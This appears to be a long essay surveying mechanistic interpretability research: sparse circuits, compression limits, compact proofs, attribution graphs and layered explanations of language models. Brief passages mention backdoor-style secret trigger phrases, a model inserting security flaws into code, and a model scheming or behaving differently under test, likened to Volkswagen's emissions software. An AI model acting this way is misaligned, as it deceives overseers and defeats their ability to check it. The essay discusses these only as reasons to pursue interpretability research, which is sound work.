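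The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks in which a model chooses between two continuations. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of parts that could still do it. They removed a part by freezing its activity at its average over the training data (mean ablation), so it no longer responded to the text. On average, the resulting circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, dense models that predicted text equally well.

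One task is to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this task has 12 nodes, which are single neurons or similarly small parts, and nine connections. Near the start of the network, one neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. Much later in the network, an attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal to the place where the closing mark belongs. These steps make up the whole mechanism, and a person can check each of the nine weights.

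Gao and colleagues tested the circuits in two ways. The model could still do the task when they froze everything outside a circuit, but did much worse when they removed only the circuit. They also used one circuit to predict a failure. A model determined whether a list needed one closing bracket or two by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text. The researchers reasoned that a very long list would dilute this average, causing the model to close a nested list with one bracket instead of two. Their prediction was correct, and long lists caused the same error in dense models of similar ability.

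However, each of these explanations covers a single behaviour and leaves out most of what the models do. The four main components of the quotation circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the explanation covers only the nine that the circuit uses. The bracket circuit's components, together with some others left out of the simplified description, have 1,500 connections in all. The researchers picked three circuits that looked simple and spent about a day on each. In a separate post, also called *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, the team acknowledges that large parts of the models remain uninterpreted.

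Even the existing explanations may be less reliable than they look. *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Jacob Drori, 2026) repeated the experiment with small models trained on simple stories. Sparse models again tended to have smaller circuits. But the search for small circuits also succeeded on a nonsense task, which was to continue a sentence with "when" after a woman's name and "is" after a man's. It found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was more than 95% accurate, while a sensible version of the task needed about ten nodes for a similar result. The search had apparently assembled a circuit for a task the model never learned.

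Drori also used a simplified version of the indirect-object task, with sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him". During the search, the two people in each sentence always had different genders, so a circuit could choose the right pronoun either by matching the first person's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second person's. Drori ran the search 100 times, and 77 runs produced a circuit that met the target. Many of these circuits used the second rule, which fails when both people have the same gender. The full model got 81% of same-gender sentences right, so it must have been doing something else. A researcher who studied only one of these circuits would have misunderstood how the model did the task.

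Drori's criticism applies to the method of extracting circuits and leaves open whether sparse training is useful. Drori's experiment, unlike the other, set removed parts to zero because this gave smaller circuits. Drori later thought that freezing them at their average might have been more faithful, but this would have meant circuits of around 100 nodes for a task as simple as matching a pronoun to a name.

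Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues consider it infeasible to build an interpretable frontier model this way or to interpret an existing one fully. They have tried training a sparse model alongside a dense one, with a translator between the two. In an early test, changing the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark made the dense model switch to the other type. They hope eventually to produce interpretable models about as capable as GPT-3. They expect complex behaviours to involve extremely large circuits that people may need AI to understand, and they accept that some behaviours may have no simple description.

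### Is ARC's standard too strict?

By ARC's standard, the quotation circuit does not explain its network, and the 432-parameter network remains unexplained even though people can describe much of what it does. That standard seems too strict if the aim is human understanding. Programmers can understand a sorting routine even if they can't calculate how often it would fail if someone changed its constants slightly. Gao and colleagues had no bit count for their bracket circuit, but they knew enough to predict a mistake that nobody had seen.

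ARC's *Competing with sampling* describes its goal as "full, algorithmic understanding", in which an algorithm takes the explanation as input and computes the estimate. It contrasts this with the "partial, human understanding" that most interpretability researchers seek. ARC does not claim to measure human understanding, and an explanation could pass the test without a person reading it.

In some respects the standard is too lenient to show that a person understands a network. ARC calls its analysis of the ten-parameter network "pretty brute force", and most of the insight in that analysis comes from the hand-built version, which the bit count does not require. If a network has only memorised facts, and nothing shorter explains its answers, ARC accepts a lookup table as the explanation. A person could read the whole table without learning any principle, because it would contain none.

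The standard is more useful for testing whether an account is really "complete". People who know what neurons 2, 4, 6, 7 and 1 do can easily feel that they understand the 432-parameter network. The bit count and the unexplained 4.7% of errors show how much they are missing, and an account of a frontier model could have similar gaps that are much harder to notice. Under a weaker standard, such as being able to describe the main steps, the 432-parameter network would count as explained even though most of its neurons are not understood.

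ARC's failure with that network is evidence about how hard complete accounts are to find, but much weaker evidence about whether people could use one, since nobody has had a complete account of the network to read. Keane's analysis suggests that a complete account might need a separate case for each of 90 pairs of positions. A patient person could work through 90 cases, but would probably want to know what they have in common.

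## Can a complete account be shortened without losing the explanation?

Some researchers doubt that systems with broad, human-like abilities follow rules short enough to replace long lists of cases. Others reply that much of what a network stores is incidental detail, which an explanation can leave out. A few small networks have short explanations, but when researchers tried to prove how well a network performs from its short explanation alone, they could account for only part of its performance.

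### The case against short explanations

In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) contrast a network with the code that trains it. The code for an image classifier or a Go-playing network fits on a few screens, and students can learn how it works. Training produces millions of weights, and nobody can explain how those weights lead to one move rather than another.

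Some things can be condensed into a few rules much more easily than others, as tic-tac-toe and Go illustrate. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules will never lose. Nobody knows a comparable list for Go. Any small set of Go rules leaves out many others that would still improve play considerably, and people have long tried, mostly without success, to distil the game into books.

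Lillicrap and Kording think the complexity comes from the world. Most adults know that balloons are rubber or foil, that children and clowns often hold them, and that the ones in a famous song are red. None of these facts follows from the others, so a brain or a network has to store each one. The training code can stay short because the network gets this information from its data. They therefore expect systems that can do many things at a human level to be harder to compress than a specialised Go program.

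Hendrycks and Hiscott add in their AI Frontiers commentary that if a paragraph could capture a terabyte-sized model, engineers could probably replace the model with something far smaller. They quote the deep-learning pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who said in 2018 that if simple rules could determine whether an image contains a pedestrian, people would have solved the problem long ago. Sarkar (2022), in *Is explainable AI a race against model complexity?*, argues that people can take in only so much from one explanation, so an explanation of a larger model has to leave out a larger share of it.

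The balloon argument works best for facts, which a reader can leave in a table. Go is a harder example, because good play is more than a list of unrelated facts, yet nobody has managed to describe it briefly. Hinton's remark shows that people could not find the rules for pedestrians themselves, but it leaves open whether they could read rules that a trained network had found. Developers already replace models with smaller ones, as far as skills are concerned. Lillicrap and Kording themselves accept that researchers may one day find an "intermediate language" in which people could write a powerful image classifier directly, without training it.

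### A theorem about simple explanations

Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, turns the case against short explanations into a theorem. It relies on Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that does a given job. For a function f, such as a model that turns texts into predictions, the definition is

$$K(f) = \min\{\,|p| : \text{program } p \text{ outputs } f(x) \text{ for every input } x\,\}$$

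where |p| is the length of the program. A function that answers "yes" to everything has a very low complexity, however many inputs it accepts. Switching to another programming language changes K by at most a fixed amount, the length of a translator between the two languages. No algorithm can compute K in general. But a model's weights and the code that runs them are together a program for f, so K(f) cannot exceed their combined size.

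Rao treats an explanation as a simpler function g that approximates the model f. According to the theorem, if K(g) is smaller than K(f) by more than a certain constant, g must give a different answer from f on at least one input. If g agreed with f on every input, the shortest program for g would also be a program for f. But it would be shorter than the shortest program for f, which is impossible.

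The theorem rules out a perfect short copy of a model whose behaviour is truly complex, but it leaves open how often a short copy would be wrong. The copy might differ from the model on only one input. That input could be a string of gibberish that nobody will ever type, or it could be a secret phrase that makes the model misbehave, which is the sort of edge case that Hendrycks and Hiscott worry about.

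Rao also argues that random functions, which assign a random yes or no to each input, are impossible to explain. Rao claims that any explanation even slightly shorter than the full list of answers will almost certainly be wrong on at least a quarter of the inputs. This cannot be right as stated, because a program that stored 60% of the answers and guessed the rest would be right about 80% of the time. The counting argument in the proof works only for explanations up to about 18% as long as the list. Even for a function with no structure, accuracy improves steadily as the explanation gets longer.

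Rao also shows that the length of an explanation can grow exponentially with the number of input dimensions. The calculation divides the input space into a grid of small cells and lists the model's output for each one. Some functions may need such a list, but a function that averages a thousand numbers can be described in one line, even though it has a thousand input dimensions.

The theorem's main weakness as a guide to human understanding is that it treats an explanation as a copy of the model. A copy has to produce an answer for every input, so it is wrong wherever it leaves something out. A mechanistic account can describe how the model reaches its outputs without listing them, because the reader can still get them from the weights. For example, "The model looks up founding years in this table" is true and far shorter than the table.

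### Structure and incidental detail

Information theory offers an exact way to separate pattern from random detail. The Kolmogorov complexity of a record is the length of the shortest program that reproduces it, counting every bit whether or not it reflects a pattern. A record of a million coin tosses has a complexity of about a million bits, because almost certainly no much shorter program can reproduce it. Yet everything important about the record fits in one sentence: somebody tossed a fair coin a million times.

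Vitányi, in *Meaningful Information*, divides the shortest description of an object x into two parts:

$$K(x) \approx \min_{T}\,\big[\,K(T) + K(x \mid T)\,\big]$$

T is a model of the regularities in x, and K(x | T) is the number of further bits needed to reproduce x exactly, given T. For a series of astronomical observations, T would contain the laws of gravity, and the remaining bits would record the measurement errors. The sophistication of x is the length of the shortest T that achieves this minimum. *Kolmogorov Last Discovery?* (2023) quotes Koppel's 1988 definition of sophistication as "the minimal amount of planning which must have gone into" a string. The coin tosses needed almost no planning, so their sophistication is close to zero even though their complexity is a million bits. A string of a million zeros also has a sophistication close to zero, but its complexity is low.

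If a frontier model resembled the astronomical observations, people would need to read only T. Facts about balloons would mostly belong to the remaining bits. But a model may not divide so well. Vitányi proves that some objects have maximal sophistication, which means that all their information is structure and the simplest explanation of each is the object itself. Kolmogorov questioned whether such objects occur in nature. Nobody knows how sophisticated a frontier model is, and no algorithm can compute sophistication in general.

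Low sophistication would not guarantee a useful explanation either. ARC gives the example of AlphaZero, a DeepMind system that learned board games by playing against itself. In principle, the rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed determine all of its weights. Its Kolmogorov complexity is therefore small, and Rao's theorem hardly restricts how short an explanation of it can be. But a person who has this short program still doesn't know why AlphaZero prefers one move to another, and would have to repeat the whole training to find out anything about its play. (The same trick saves little for a language model, because the program would have to include the training text, which usually takes up more space than the weights.)

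One response is to limit how long the program may run. ARC suggests describing AlphaZero by a series of programs, each longer than the last but faster. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) proposes measuring epiplexity, the amount of structure that an observer with limited computing power can extract from data, whether or not that structure matters for a particular task. Both approaches are closer to what a human reader needs, since a reader can't rerun the training.

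### Proving accuracy from a mechanism

A compact proof tests a mechanistic explanation by how much accuracy the proof can guarantee for a given amount of computation. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) points out that this test works however the explanation was produced. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross and colleagues tried it on 151 versions of the transformer that picks the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each version has one attention head and no MLP, and their average accuracy is 99.92%.

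All of these networks work the same way. The head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as it would give a number smaller by one, and it copies what it attends to into the output. Given 21, 20, 8 and 3, it puts about 77% of its attention on the 21 and nearly all the rest on the 20, so the network answers 21. The order of the numbers hardly matters, and neither does a direct path that carries the last number to the output without passing through the head.

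The brute-force proof ignores all this and runs the network on every possible input, of which there are 64⁴, or nearly 17 million.

A shorter proof uses the fact that attention works by averaging. The network is guaranteed to handle 21, 20, 8 and 3 correctly if it handles every simpler input made from the largest of those numbers, the last one and at most one other, such as 21, 20, 20 and 3. The proof therefore only has to check combinations of three numbers, and since order hardly matters, it can assume the least favourable order for each. Researchers call the proof cubic because the computation required grows with the cube of the vocabulary size.

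The sub-cubic proofs also use the fact that attention depends almost entirely on a number's size. They group all the numbers well below the largest and assume that the network always receives the worst case from that group. They also calculate the direct path's worst effect separately, rather than for every possible largest number.

| Proof | What it uses | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
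|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | Nothing about the mechanism | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Cubic | Attention averages, and order hardly matters | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | Attention also depends on size | 2²¹ | 70.2% |

The cubic proof takes about four million times fewer operations than brute force, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. The sub-cubic proof takes 16 times fewer operations than the cubic proof, but the accuracy it guarantees is another 25 points lower. Without an algebraic trick for adding up worst cases, the sub-cubic proof guarantees only 34.9% accuracy.

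The lost accuracy comes from small irregularities in the weights. The head's attention pattern is the product of four tables of numbers, and in that product the preference for larger numbers is about 620 times stronger than the next strongest pattern, so a reader can safely ignore the rest. To shorten the proof further, Gross and colleagues tried to simplify the individual tables without multiplying them together. They then had to assume that the leftover errors, which look like noise, combined in the worst possible way. This made the error bound orders of magnitude larger than the real error, so the guarantee was useless. The researchers suspect that there is often no short, human-readable reason why such noise doesn't build up from one part of a network to the next.

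"Attend to the largest number and copy it" is therefore a true explanation that doesn't establish how reliable the network is. A person who knows it can predict almost every answer, but to be sure that the network is right more than 70% of the time, they need a longer proof or many test runs. Requiring an explanation to prove reliability may be asking too much, because a proof has to allow for small errors all adding up, while engineers in most fields assume that they mostly cancel. Gross and colleagues suggest estimating the typical case instead, as ARC does, though the typical case matters less to someone worried about rare failures.

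### Opening the black box in modular addition

Apparent noise can also turn out to have a pattern. For example, researchers thought they understood the small transformer that learned modular addition while part of it was still unexplained.

Nanda and colleagues worked out its trigonometric algorithm in 2023. Imagine the numbers from 0 to 58 spaced evenly round a clock. The network represents a number a as a point on the circle, with coordinates cos(ka) and sin(ka). The frequency k determines how many times the numbers wind round the circle, and the network uses a handful of different frequencies. To add a and b, it gives every possible answer c the score

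$$\cos(k(a+b-c)),$$

which is highest when c is the correct sum, allowing for wrap-around. Adding up the scores for several frequencies makes the correct answer stand out.

This account described what went into the network's MLP and what came out, but not what happened in between. In one variant of the network, the attention heads take the average of the points for a and b. The average lies at the angle k(a+b)/2, half the required one, so the MLP has to double it. Researchers confirmed that it does by running it on every pair of numbers. The result was in effect a lookup table with 3,481 (59²) rows, which did not explain how the 512 neurons double the angle.

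Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, replaced the table with a formula. They noticed that each neuron works mainly with one frequency and has its own angle φ, and that these angles are spread fairly evenly round the circle. On the output side, the neuron's angle is almost exactly 2φ. The sum of the neurons' contributions then approximates an integral, the area under a curve:

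$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi} \max\!\big(0,\ \cos(\tfrac{k}{2}(a+b)+\phi)\big)\,\cos(kc+2\phi)\,d\phi \;=\; \tfrac{2}{3}\cos(k(a+b-c))$$

Each neuron supplies one thin rectangle in an estimate of the area under the curve, and the total is proportional to the score the algorithm needs.

Yip and colleagues also explained a weaker signal that most neurons carry at twice their main frequency. When a and b are on opposite sides of the circle, their average is close to the centre and the main signal almost disappears. The weaker signal then helps identify the right answer, so dismissing it as noise would leave out part of the mechanism.

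The formula is a good approximation, with an actual error of 3% to 5%. Yip and colleagues could prove an upper limit on the error from the weights alone, in far less time than it takes to run every input, but that limit was 48% to 70%. The rectangles overlap in some places and leave gaps in others. These errors partly cancel, but the researchers know no quick way to calculate by how much. The explanation also fits some networks better than others. Of the 151 networks they trained, 100 had the same main frequency going into and coming out of every neuron, and in 78 of those the doubling of φ was clear at every important frequency.

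If an account falls back on a lookup table, it may only mean that nobody has found the pattern yet. The modular addition example is weaker evidence against Lillicrap and Kording, because modular addition is a simple rule and a network that has learned it ought to have a short explanation. A language model has also learned about things in the world, such as balloons, and that knowledge may not reduce to a simple rule.

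### Language models

Researchers have begun to apply both approaches to small language models. Gross and colleagues had to devise their proofs by hand, which is impractical for a large model. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) sets out a general recipe for turning a crosscoder, a dictionary of features shared by all of a model's layers, into a proof. The researchers tested it on a model with 33 million parameters that writes simple stories. They obtained meaningful guarantees within single MLP layers but none for the whole model, because errors grow from layer to layer:

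$$\varepsilon_l \le K_l\,\varepsilon_{l-1} + \text{new error in layer } l$$

Here ε is the limit on the error after a given layer, and K_l (unrelated to Kolmogorov complexity) is the largest factor by which layer l can magnify a difference in its input.

Much of the new error arises where several features act on the same neuron. In an ordinary crosscoder, the strongest feature accounts on average for only 30% of the features' combined effect on a neuron. The researchers raised this to 60%, with almost no loss of accuracy, by penalising overlaps during training. In one crosscoder trained this way, keeping only the strongest feature at each neuron preserved 63% of the performance, compared with 10% for an ordinary one. How briefly someone can explain a network evidently depends a good deal on how they divide it into features.

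In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) split the 24 main weight tables of a four-layer, 67-million-parameter model into simple pieces. Each piece reads one direction in the activations and writes to another. They trained the pieces so that as few as possible would matter for any one token. About 10,000 pieces remained in use, and an average of 205 matter for each token.

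To follow a single prediction, a reader would therefore have to consider only 2% of the pieces. But so far, the full set is not clearly shorter than the original tables. Each piece consists of 1,536 or 3,840 numbers, depending on which table it comes from, so 10,000 pieces contain between 15 and 38 million numbers. The tables contain 28 million.

The pieces that a token needs do not capture everything the model does. When Bushnaq and colleagues ran the model with only those pieces, it predicted text about as well as the full model had 8% to 12% of the way through its training. They also traced how the model closes an angle bracket and reduced the explanation to 14 pieces. Removing two of these cut the probability of the correct bracket from 55% to 5%, so those two clearly matter, but the researchers describe the actual computation as "far more intricate".

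Bushnaq and colleagues also warn that short explanations of single predictions may not add up to an explanation of the model. Someone could make up a separate piece for every text in the training data, each designed to reproduce the model's output for that text. A single piece would then explain each prediction perfectly, but the whole collection would be a giant lookup table that could be built without looking inside the model. To exclude such explanations, they require that removing any combination of the unneeded pieces leaves the output unchanged. Their own pieces pass this test only in part. Removing the most harmful combinations found in a brief search did limited damage, but removing those found in a longer search ruined the model's predictions. They aren't sure whether this is good enough to combine explanations of single predictions into an account of the whole model.

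### Making short descriptions the goal

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* observes that mechanistic interpretability still relies more on human judgement than on compact mathematical principles. Some researchers want to replace part of that judgement with an algorithm that minimises the description length of the explanation. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025), an earlier paper on splitting up weights, derives its training objective from this idea. The objective is to divide a network into components so that those used on any one input take as few bits as possible to describe. Researchers still have to choose how finely to divide the network, and at one extreme all the components merge back into the original weights.

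Gauderis and colleagues turn the idea into a general framework. They would consider every explanation that is faithful to within a chosen tolerance and pick the one with the lowest total cost:

$$L = L_{\text{representation}} + L_{\text{interpretation}}$$

The number of bits needed to describe a model's parts and their connections depends only on how someone has divided the model. Splitting a part into simpler ones reduces the bits needed to describe the parts but adds connections, so there is a level of detail that gives the shortest description. The reader must also relate the parts to concepts they already have, and how much work this takes differs from reader to reader. A shorter description is an improvement only if the bits it saves outweigh the interpretive work it adds.

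Only the representation cost is easy to calculate, so most researchers minimise that and hope that the parts will make sense to people. Gauderis and colleagues conjecture that this often works because the regularities that a model exploits tend to be ones that people use to understand the same task. They have not yet turned their framework into a practical tool. Bushnaq and colleagues want to shorten the description of the computation, but they know of no principled way to measure how simple a computation is. Their method instead keeps down the description length of the weights that the model uses on an input.

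Even with a perfect measure, a short file need not be intelligible. AlphaZero's short recipe is a clear counterexample to Rao's claim that Kolmogorov complexity is the least mental effort a person needs to understand a function. As Vitányi points out, the shortest program for anything contains no redundancy, so it would look like random bits to a reader. Similarly, nobody can learn from a textbook compressed into a zip file. People rely on names, repetition and worked examples, all of which take up space. Even the one-line integral for modular addition is short only for readers who know calculus, because the explanation would have to include the calculus for anyone else.

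## Could people read the account through layers of summary?

A long account might still be usable if nobody had to read much of it. In a layered account, the top level would be a short description of the whole model, and each statement would link to a more detailed one, down to single features and weights. A reader with a question would read only the branch that deals with it.

Layers of summary could greatly reduce how much a person has to read. A 360-billion-word account of Kimi K2 would fill 720 million pages of 500 words each. If each page held twenty statements, and each statement were explained on its own page, eight levels of pages could hold the whole account. Someone who followed one branch from top to bottom would read eight pages, which takes about 16 minutes.

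Reading the account through layers of summary works only if a network's parts fall into groups that a person can summarise, and if each summary remains true whatever is in the parts of the account the reader hasn't read. Researchers have some evidence for the first condition and much less for the second.

### Looking for organs

In *Interpretability Dreams* (2023), Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah compares most research on circuits to the study of tiny veins. He hopes to find larger structures in neural networks, comparable to the heart or the respiratory system, which people can understand without keeping track of the cells and molecules that make them up. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) compare features to cells in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, but warn that the notion of a feature is still fuzzy, while biologists know exactly what a cell is.

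The best evidence for larger structures comes from image models, where features often form families. The members of one family might detect the same shape at different angles, with connections that follow the same pattern. A single description with the angle left blank can replace a separate description of each member. Language models may have families too, since some contain neurons that respond to a particular word in a particular language. If a model had such a feature for each of 10,000 words in each of 50 languages, one sentence, a list of the words and a list of the languages would replace half a million entries.

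In one experiment on an image model, the connections between neurons were enough to arrange them on a map with related neurons close together. Superposition probably hides any such map in a language model, because features that share neurons interfere least when they are unrelated. Olah calls the whole programme extremely speculative.

The lower levels would still matter even if people rarely read them. Mathematicians seldom work from axioms and programmers seldom read machine code, but both can check a claim at that level. Olah also expects the details to show where a summary fails. The ideal gas law, for example, works well until the gas condenses into a liquid, and predicting that exception takes a theory of molecules.

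### Building the levels

Ordinary feature dictionaries have no levels, and their entries are often narrower than a reader would like. *Circuit Tracing* tested twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Features also became more specific as the dictionary grew. General features can leave out some cases because narrower features cover them, as with a feature for American cities other than New York and Los Angeles.

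The researchers think they probably need a hierarchical dictionary, with both broad and narrow features. One candidate is the Matryoshka autoencoder, named after Russian nesting dolls. Training pushes the first part of the dictionary to reproduce the model's activations as well as it can on its own, then does the same for a larger part that includes the first, and so on. This encourages broad concepts to appear in the first part. A meta-autoencoder instead breaks down the features in a finished dictionary. For example, it might break a feature for Einstein into one for physics and one for Germany.

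*Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Circuit Discovery* (2025) describes a method that finds circuits at several levels of detail, down to single neurons. Many neurons inside components that coarser methods had marked as important turned out to be irrelevant to the task. A reader who wanted the detail behind the summary "this component matters" might therefore have much less to read than the component's size suggests.

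A neat set of levels can still misdescribe how the network works. Causal abstraction is a way of testing for this. It starts with a simple description H, which has a few variables, and a rule τ that translates the network's internal state into values of those variables. Someone then changes a variable in the description (intervention J) and makes the corresponding change in the network N (intervention I). The description is a causal abstraction of the network if

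$$\tau\big(N_I(x)\big) = H_J\big(\tau(x)\big)$$

for every input x and every permitted pair of interventions. In words, changing the network and translating the result must give the same values as changing the description directly.

A network that adds three numbers, a, b and c, might have one neuron that holds a + b and another that holds c, and output the sum of the two neurons' values. One description is that the network adds the first two numbers and then the third. A rival description is that it adds the last two and then the first. Both descriptions predict every output correctly.

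Interventions can distinguish the two descriptions. On the inputs 4, 5 and 7, the first neuron holds 9. Copying this 9 into the run on 1, 2 and 3 makes the network output 9 + 3 = 12. The first description also gives 12 when its variable a + b is set to 9. The corresponding step in the rival description sets b + c to 5 + 7 = 12, which gives 1 + 12 = 13. In the network, copying the first neuron gives 12, copying the second gives 10, and copying both gives 16, so no copying of neurons between the two runs produces 13. The rival description is therefore wrong about the mechanism, even though it gives the correct output for every input.

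The condition suits a layered account because it can test each level against the one below. If a circuit diagram passes the test against the network, and a summary passes it against the diagram, the summary also passes against the network. In practice, the matches are approximate, so errors can add up. Eight levels have seven links, so if each link failed 1% of the time, the top level could be wrong about the network on up to 7% of tests.

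Lindsey and colleagues ran a similar test on the Dallas question. In their summary, Claude 3.5 Haiku reaches "Austin" by way of Texas. They took the California features from a question about Oakland and substituted them for the Texas features in the Dallas question. The model answered "Sacramento", as the summary predicted. Some replacements that were not American states needed a stronger intervention, so the features for those places may not fit the mechanism as well. A few successful swaps also fall far short of the full condition, which covers every input.

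### A trial with attribution graphs

Anthropic's researchers produced these summaries from attribution graphs, which they introduced in March 2025. An attribution graph is a diagram of the steps a model takes to produce a single token. The graphs are a good test of layered reading because people can move between a simple diagram and the features behind it.

To make a graph, the researchers run a prompt through their stand-in for the model, which has features in place of MLPs. They add error terms to make up for what the features miss and hold fixed which tokens each attention head attends to. The input to each feature is then a sum of contributions from earlier parts of the graph. A feature's contribution is its activity multiplied by the strength of the connection.

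Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections, so an algorithm prunes the graph. It first works out what share of each node's input comes from each earlier node, ignoring whether the effect is positive or negative. It then multiplies the shares along every path and adds up the paths. If A is the table of direct shares, the table of total influence is

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots$$

If one feature supplies 60% of a second feature's input, and the second supplies 50% of the output's input, the first has a 30% influence on the output through that path. The algorithm keeps the nodes and connections with the most influence. The default setting typically removes nine-tenths of the nodes, and those that remain explain about a fifth less of the behaviour than the full set.

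For one prompt, which asked the model to complete an acronym, the researchers compared four settings. The completeness score is roughly the share of the important nodes' input that the remaining graph accounts for:

| Nodes kept | Completeness score |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

A diagram with 27 nodes might fit on a page, but it leaves out about two-fifths of that input. Many pruned graphs have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections.

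In *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs*, Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026) also found that, in a variety of language models, a small set of nodes, mostly in the early layers, was enough to reproduce the model's probabilities for its most likely next words. A summary of those nodes would be less informative about unlikely words, which matter to someone worried about rare failures.

After the pruning, people name the features and merge those with similar roles into "supernodes", all by hand. In one example, a small model completed "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The researchers merged three features that responded to the word "digital" in different contexts and with different capitalisation, because only the word's first letter mattered for the acronym. They tried to automate the merging, but no method could produce all the groupings they needed.

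The right grouping of features depends on the question. The three "digital" features belong together in an explanation of an acronym, but someone asking how the model handles capital letters would need to keep them apart. A layered account with fixed upper levels would be poorly suited to some questions, and writing new ones for each question would take a lot of work.

It's also hard to say how much of the model's behaviour the merged diagrams explain. The researchers chose not to measure this, because the diagrams often leave out parts that are necessary but dull, such as a feature that recognises a maths problem.

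Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that understanding the circuits took a few hours of human effort, even for prompts of tens of words. At three hours per graph, explaining every token of a 300-token answer would take 900 hours, or more than five months of full-time work, though many of the graphs would presumably overlap.

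Some of the failures come from holding attention fixed. In one multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended, the model correctly chose option B, 1945. The graph traced this choice to a feature that is active on the text of the correct option. A reader who followed the summaries down to this graph would not learn how the model identified 1945 as correct, because that step depends on where the attention heads attend.

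A graph also explains only one prompt, whereas the upper levels of an account have to hold for many. The researchers tried to draw a general map of how features affect one another, but many of the strongest connections had no effect because they linked features that are never active together. Weighting the connections by how often features occur together removed many of these, but it can also hide cases in which one feature matters because it keeps another switched off.

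They had more success with sums of two numbers below 100. Given 36 + 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku estimates the size of the answer along one path and computes its last digit, 5, along another. Combining the results gives 95. When the researchers suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98. Only the last digit changed, as one would expect from two separate paths.

Even here, the researchers mislabelled several features until they tested them on every pair of numbers. For instance, they first labelled a feature for "6 plus 9" as one for any sum ending in 5. Such mistakes would mislead readers of a layered account, who have only the labels to help them choose which branch to open.

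Some later circuits are much easier to read. Leo Gao's post *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025) compares OpenAI's weight-sparse models with the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2. That circuit contains over two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, more than 1,500 in total. In the sparse models, about half a dozen channels and neurons can explain a behaviour of similar complexity, and a person can often understand the circuit fully in a day. But OpenAI trained these small models to be readable. Gao guesses that the technique could extend to existing models, and applying it to them would better test whether the hours per prompt can be reduced.

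### What the unopened pages might contain

A comment under Gao's post considers whether a person could answer any question about a model without delegating the work to another system. This seems unattainable, even with faster reading, because AI systems absorb more detail about the world than anyone can remember.

The commenter argues that a person using a layered account could not be certain of an answer after looking up only the relevant details, even with plenty of time. They would also have to show that "there's no hidden structure anywhere in the AI that invalidates your answer", which again requires the detail of the whole model.

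The defender could then settle for an answer that is well supported but not certain. The commenter used to be more optimistic about this approach, but now thinks self-repair and negative heads make it hard in practice. Settling for this would also give up much of the original ambition, since researchers with more modest goals also look for well-supported answers.

Self-repair happens when other parts of a network make up for one that researchers have removed. Negative heads are attention heads that lower the score of the answer the rest of the model favours. In an invented example, one head adds 3 points to the score for "Mary", and a negative head responds to it by subtracting 1, for a total of 2. If researchers switch off the first head, the negative head subtracts nothing and a previously inactive backup head adds 1, so the total falls only from 2 to 1.

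A reader who opened only the first head's page would have expected the total to fall by 3 points, to −1. The page was accurate, but the prediction was wrong because the total also depended on two other heads, one of which normally does nothing.

Attribution graphs are especially likely to miss such parts because by default they show only active features. Anthropic found that Claude 3.5 Haiku declines by default to answer questions about people, and that features for familiar names switch this refusal off. It names the sport Michael Jordan plays but declines to answer about the unknown "Michael Batkin". When the researchers interfered with this mechanism, the model answered that Batkin played chess. A graph of the answer about Jordan would not show the refusal features, since they are off. The researchers found these features by comparing prompts about known and unknown people, so they already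 had some idea of what to look for.

Programmers face a milder version of this problem. They can often rely on one function in a large program without reading the rest, because programming languages restrict which other code can change its variables. A transformer has no comparable restriction, because any later layer can read what an earlier one adds to the residual stream.

The objection matters more for some questions than for others. A reader can learn how the model usually gets from Dallas to Austin by following one branch and confirming it with a swap. But to conclude that no input will make the model put security flaws into code, the reader would have to check every branch.

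There may be no top level to start from. Another commenter on *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, a mathematician, asks whether people might have a valid explanation for every small region of the data but none for the whole.

### Engines and certificates

Bushnaq's advice to learn about combustion engines before studying every cable of a car suggests a partial reply, which is that understanding a principle gives readers good reason to skip some details. Someone who understands how an engine drives the wheels can answer a question about the car's speed without reading the radio's wiring diagram. Comparable principles for language models could let readers safely skip many branches of the account.

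But principles describe how something normally works. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. A thorough knowledge of combustion would not have revealed the software. Similarly, it may be hard to tell from a model's behaviour whether it is scheming, which is Gao's main example of a question that mechanistic understanding could help to settle. Bushnaq is discussing what researchers should look for first, and leaves the search for exceptions until later.

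A program might do that search by calculating, for each page, a limit on how much everything outside the branch can affect the answer. Suppose that, for every question about the capital of an American state, the mechanism on the page gives the right city a lead of at least 4 points over any other word. If the program proves that the rest of the network cannot reduce this lead by more than 1.5 points, nothing on the other pages can overturn the answer. If the best limit it can prove is 10 points, the limit is too loose to guarantee the answer, even if the true effect is tiny. The error limits for the small story-writing model as a whole had this problem.

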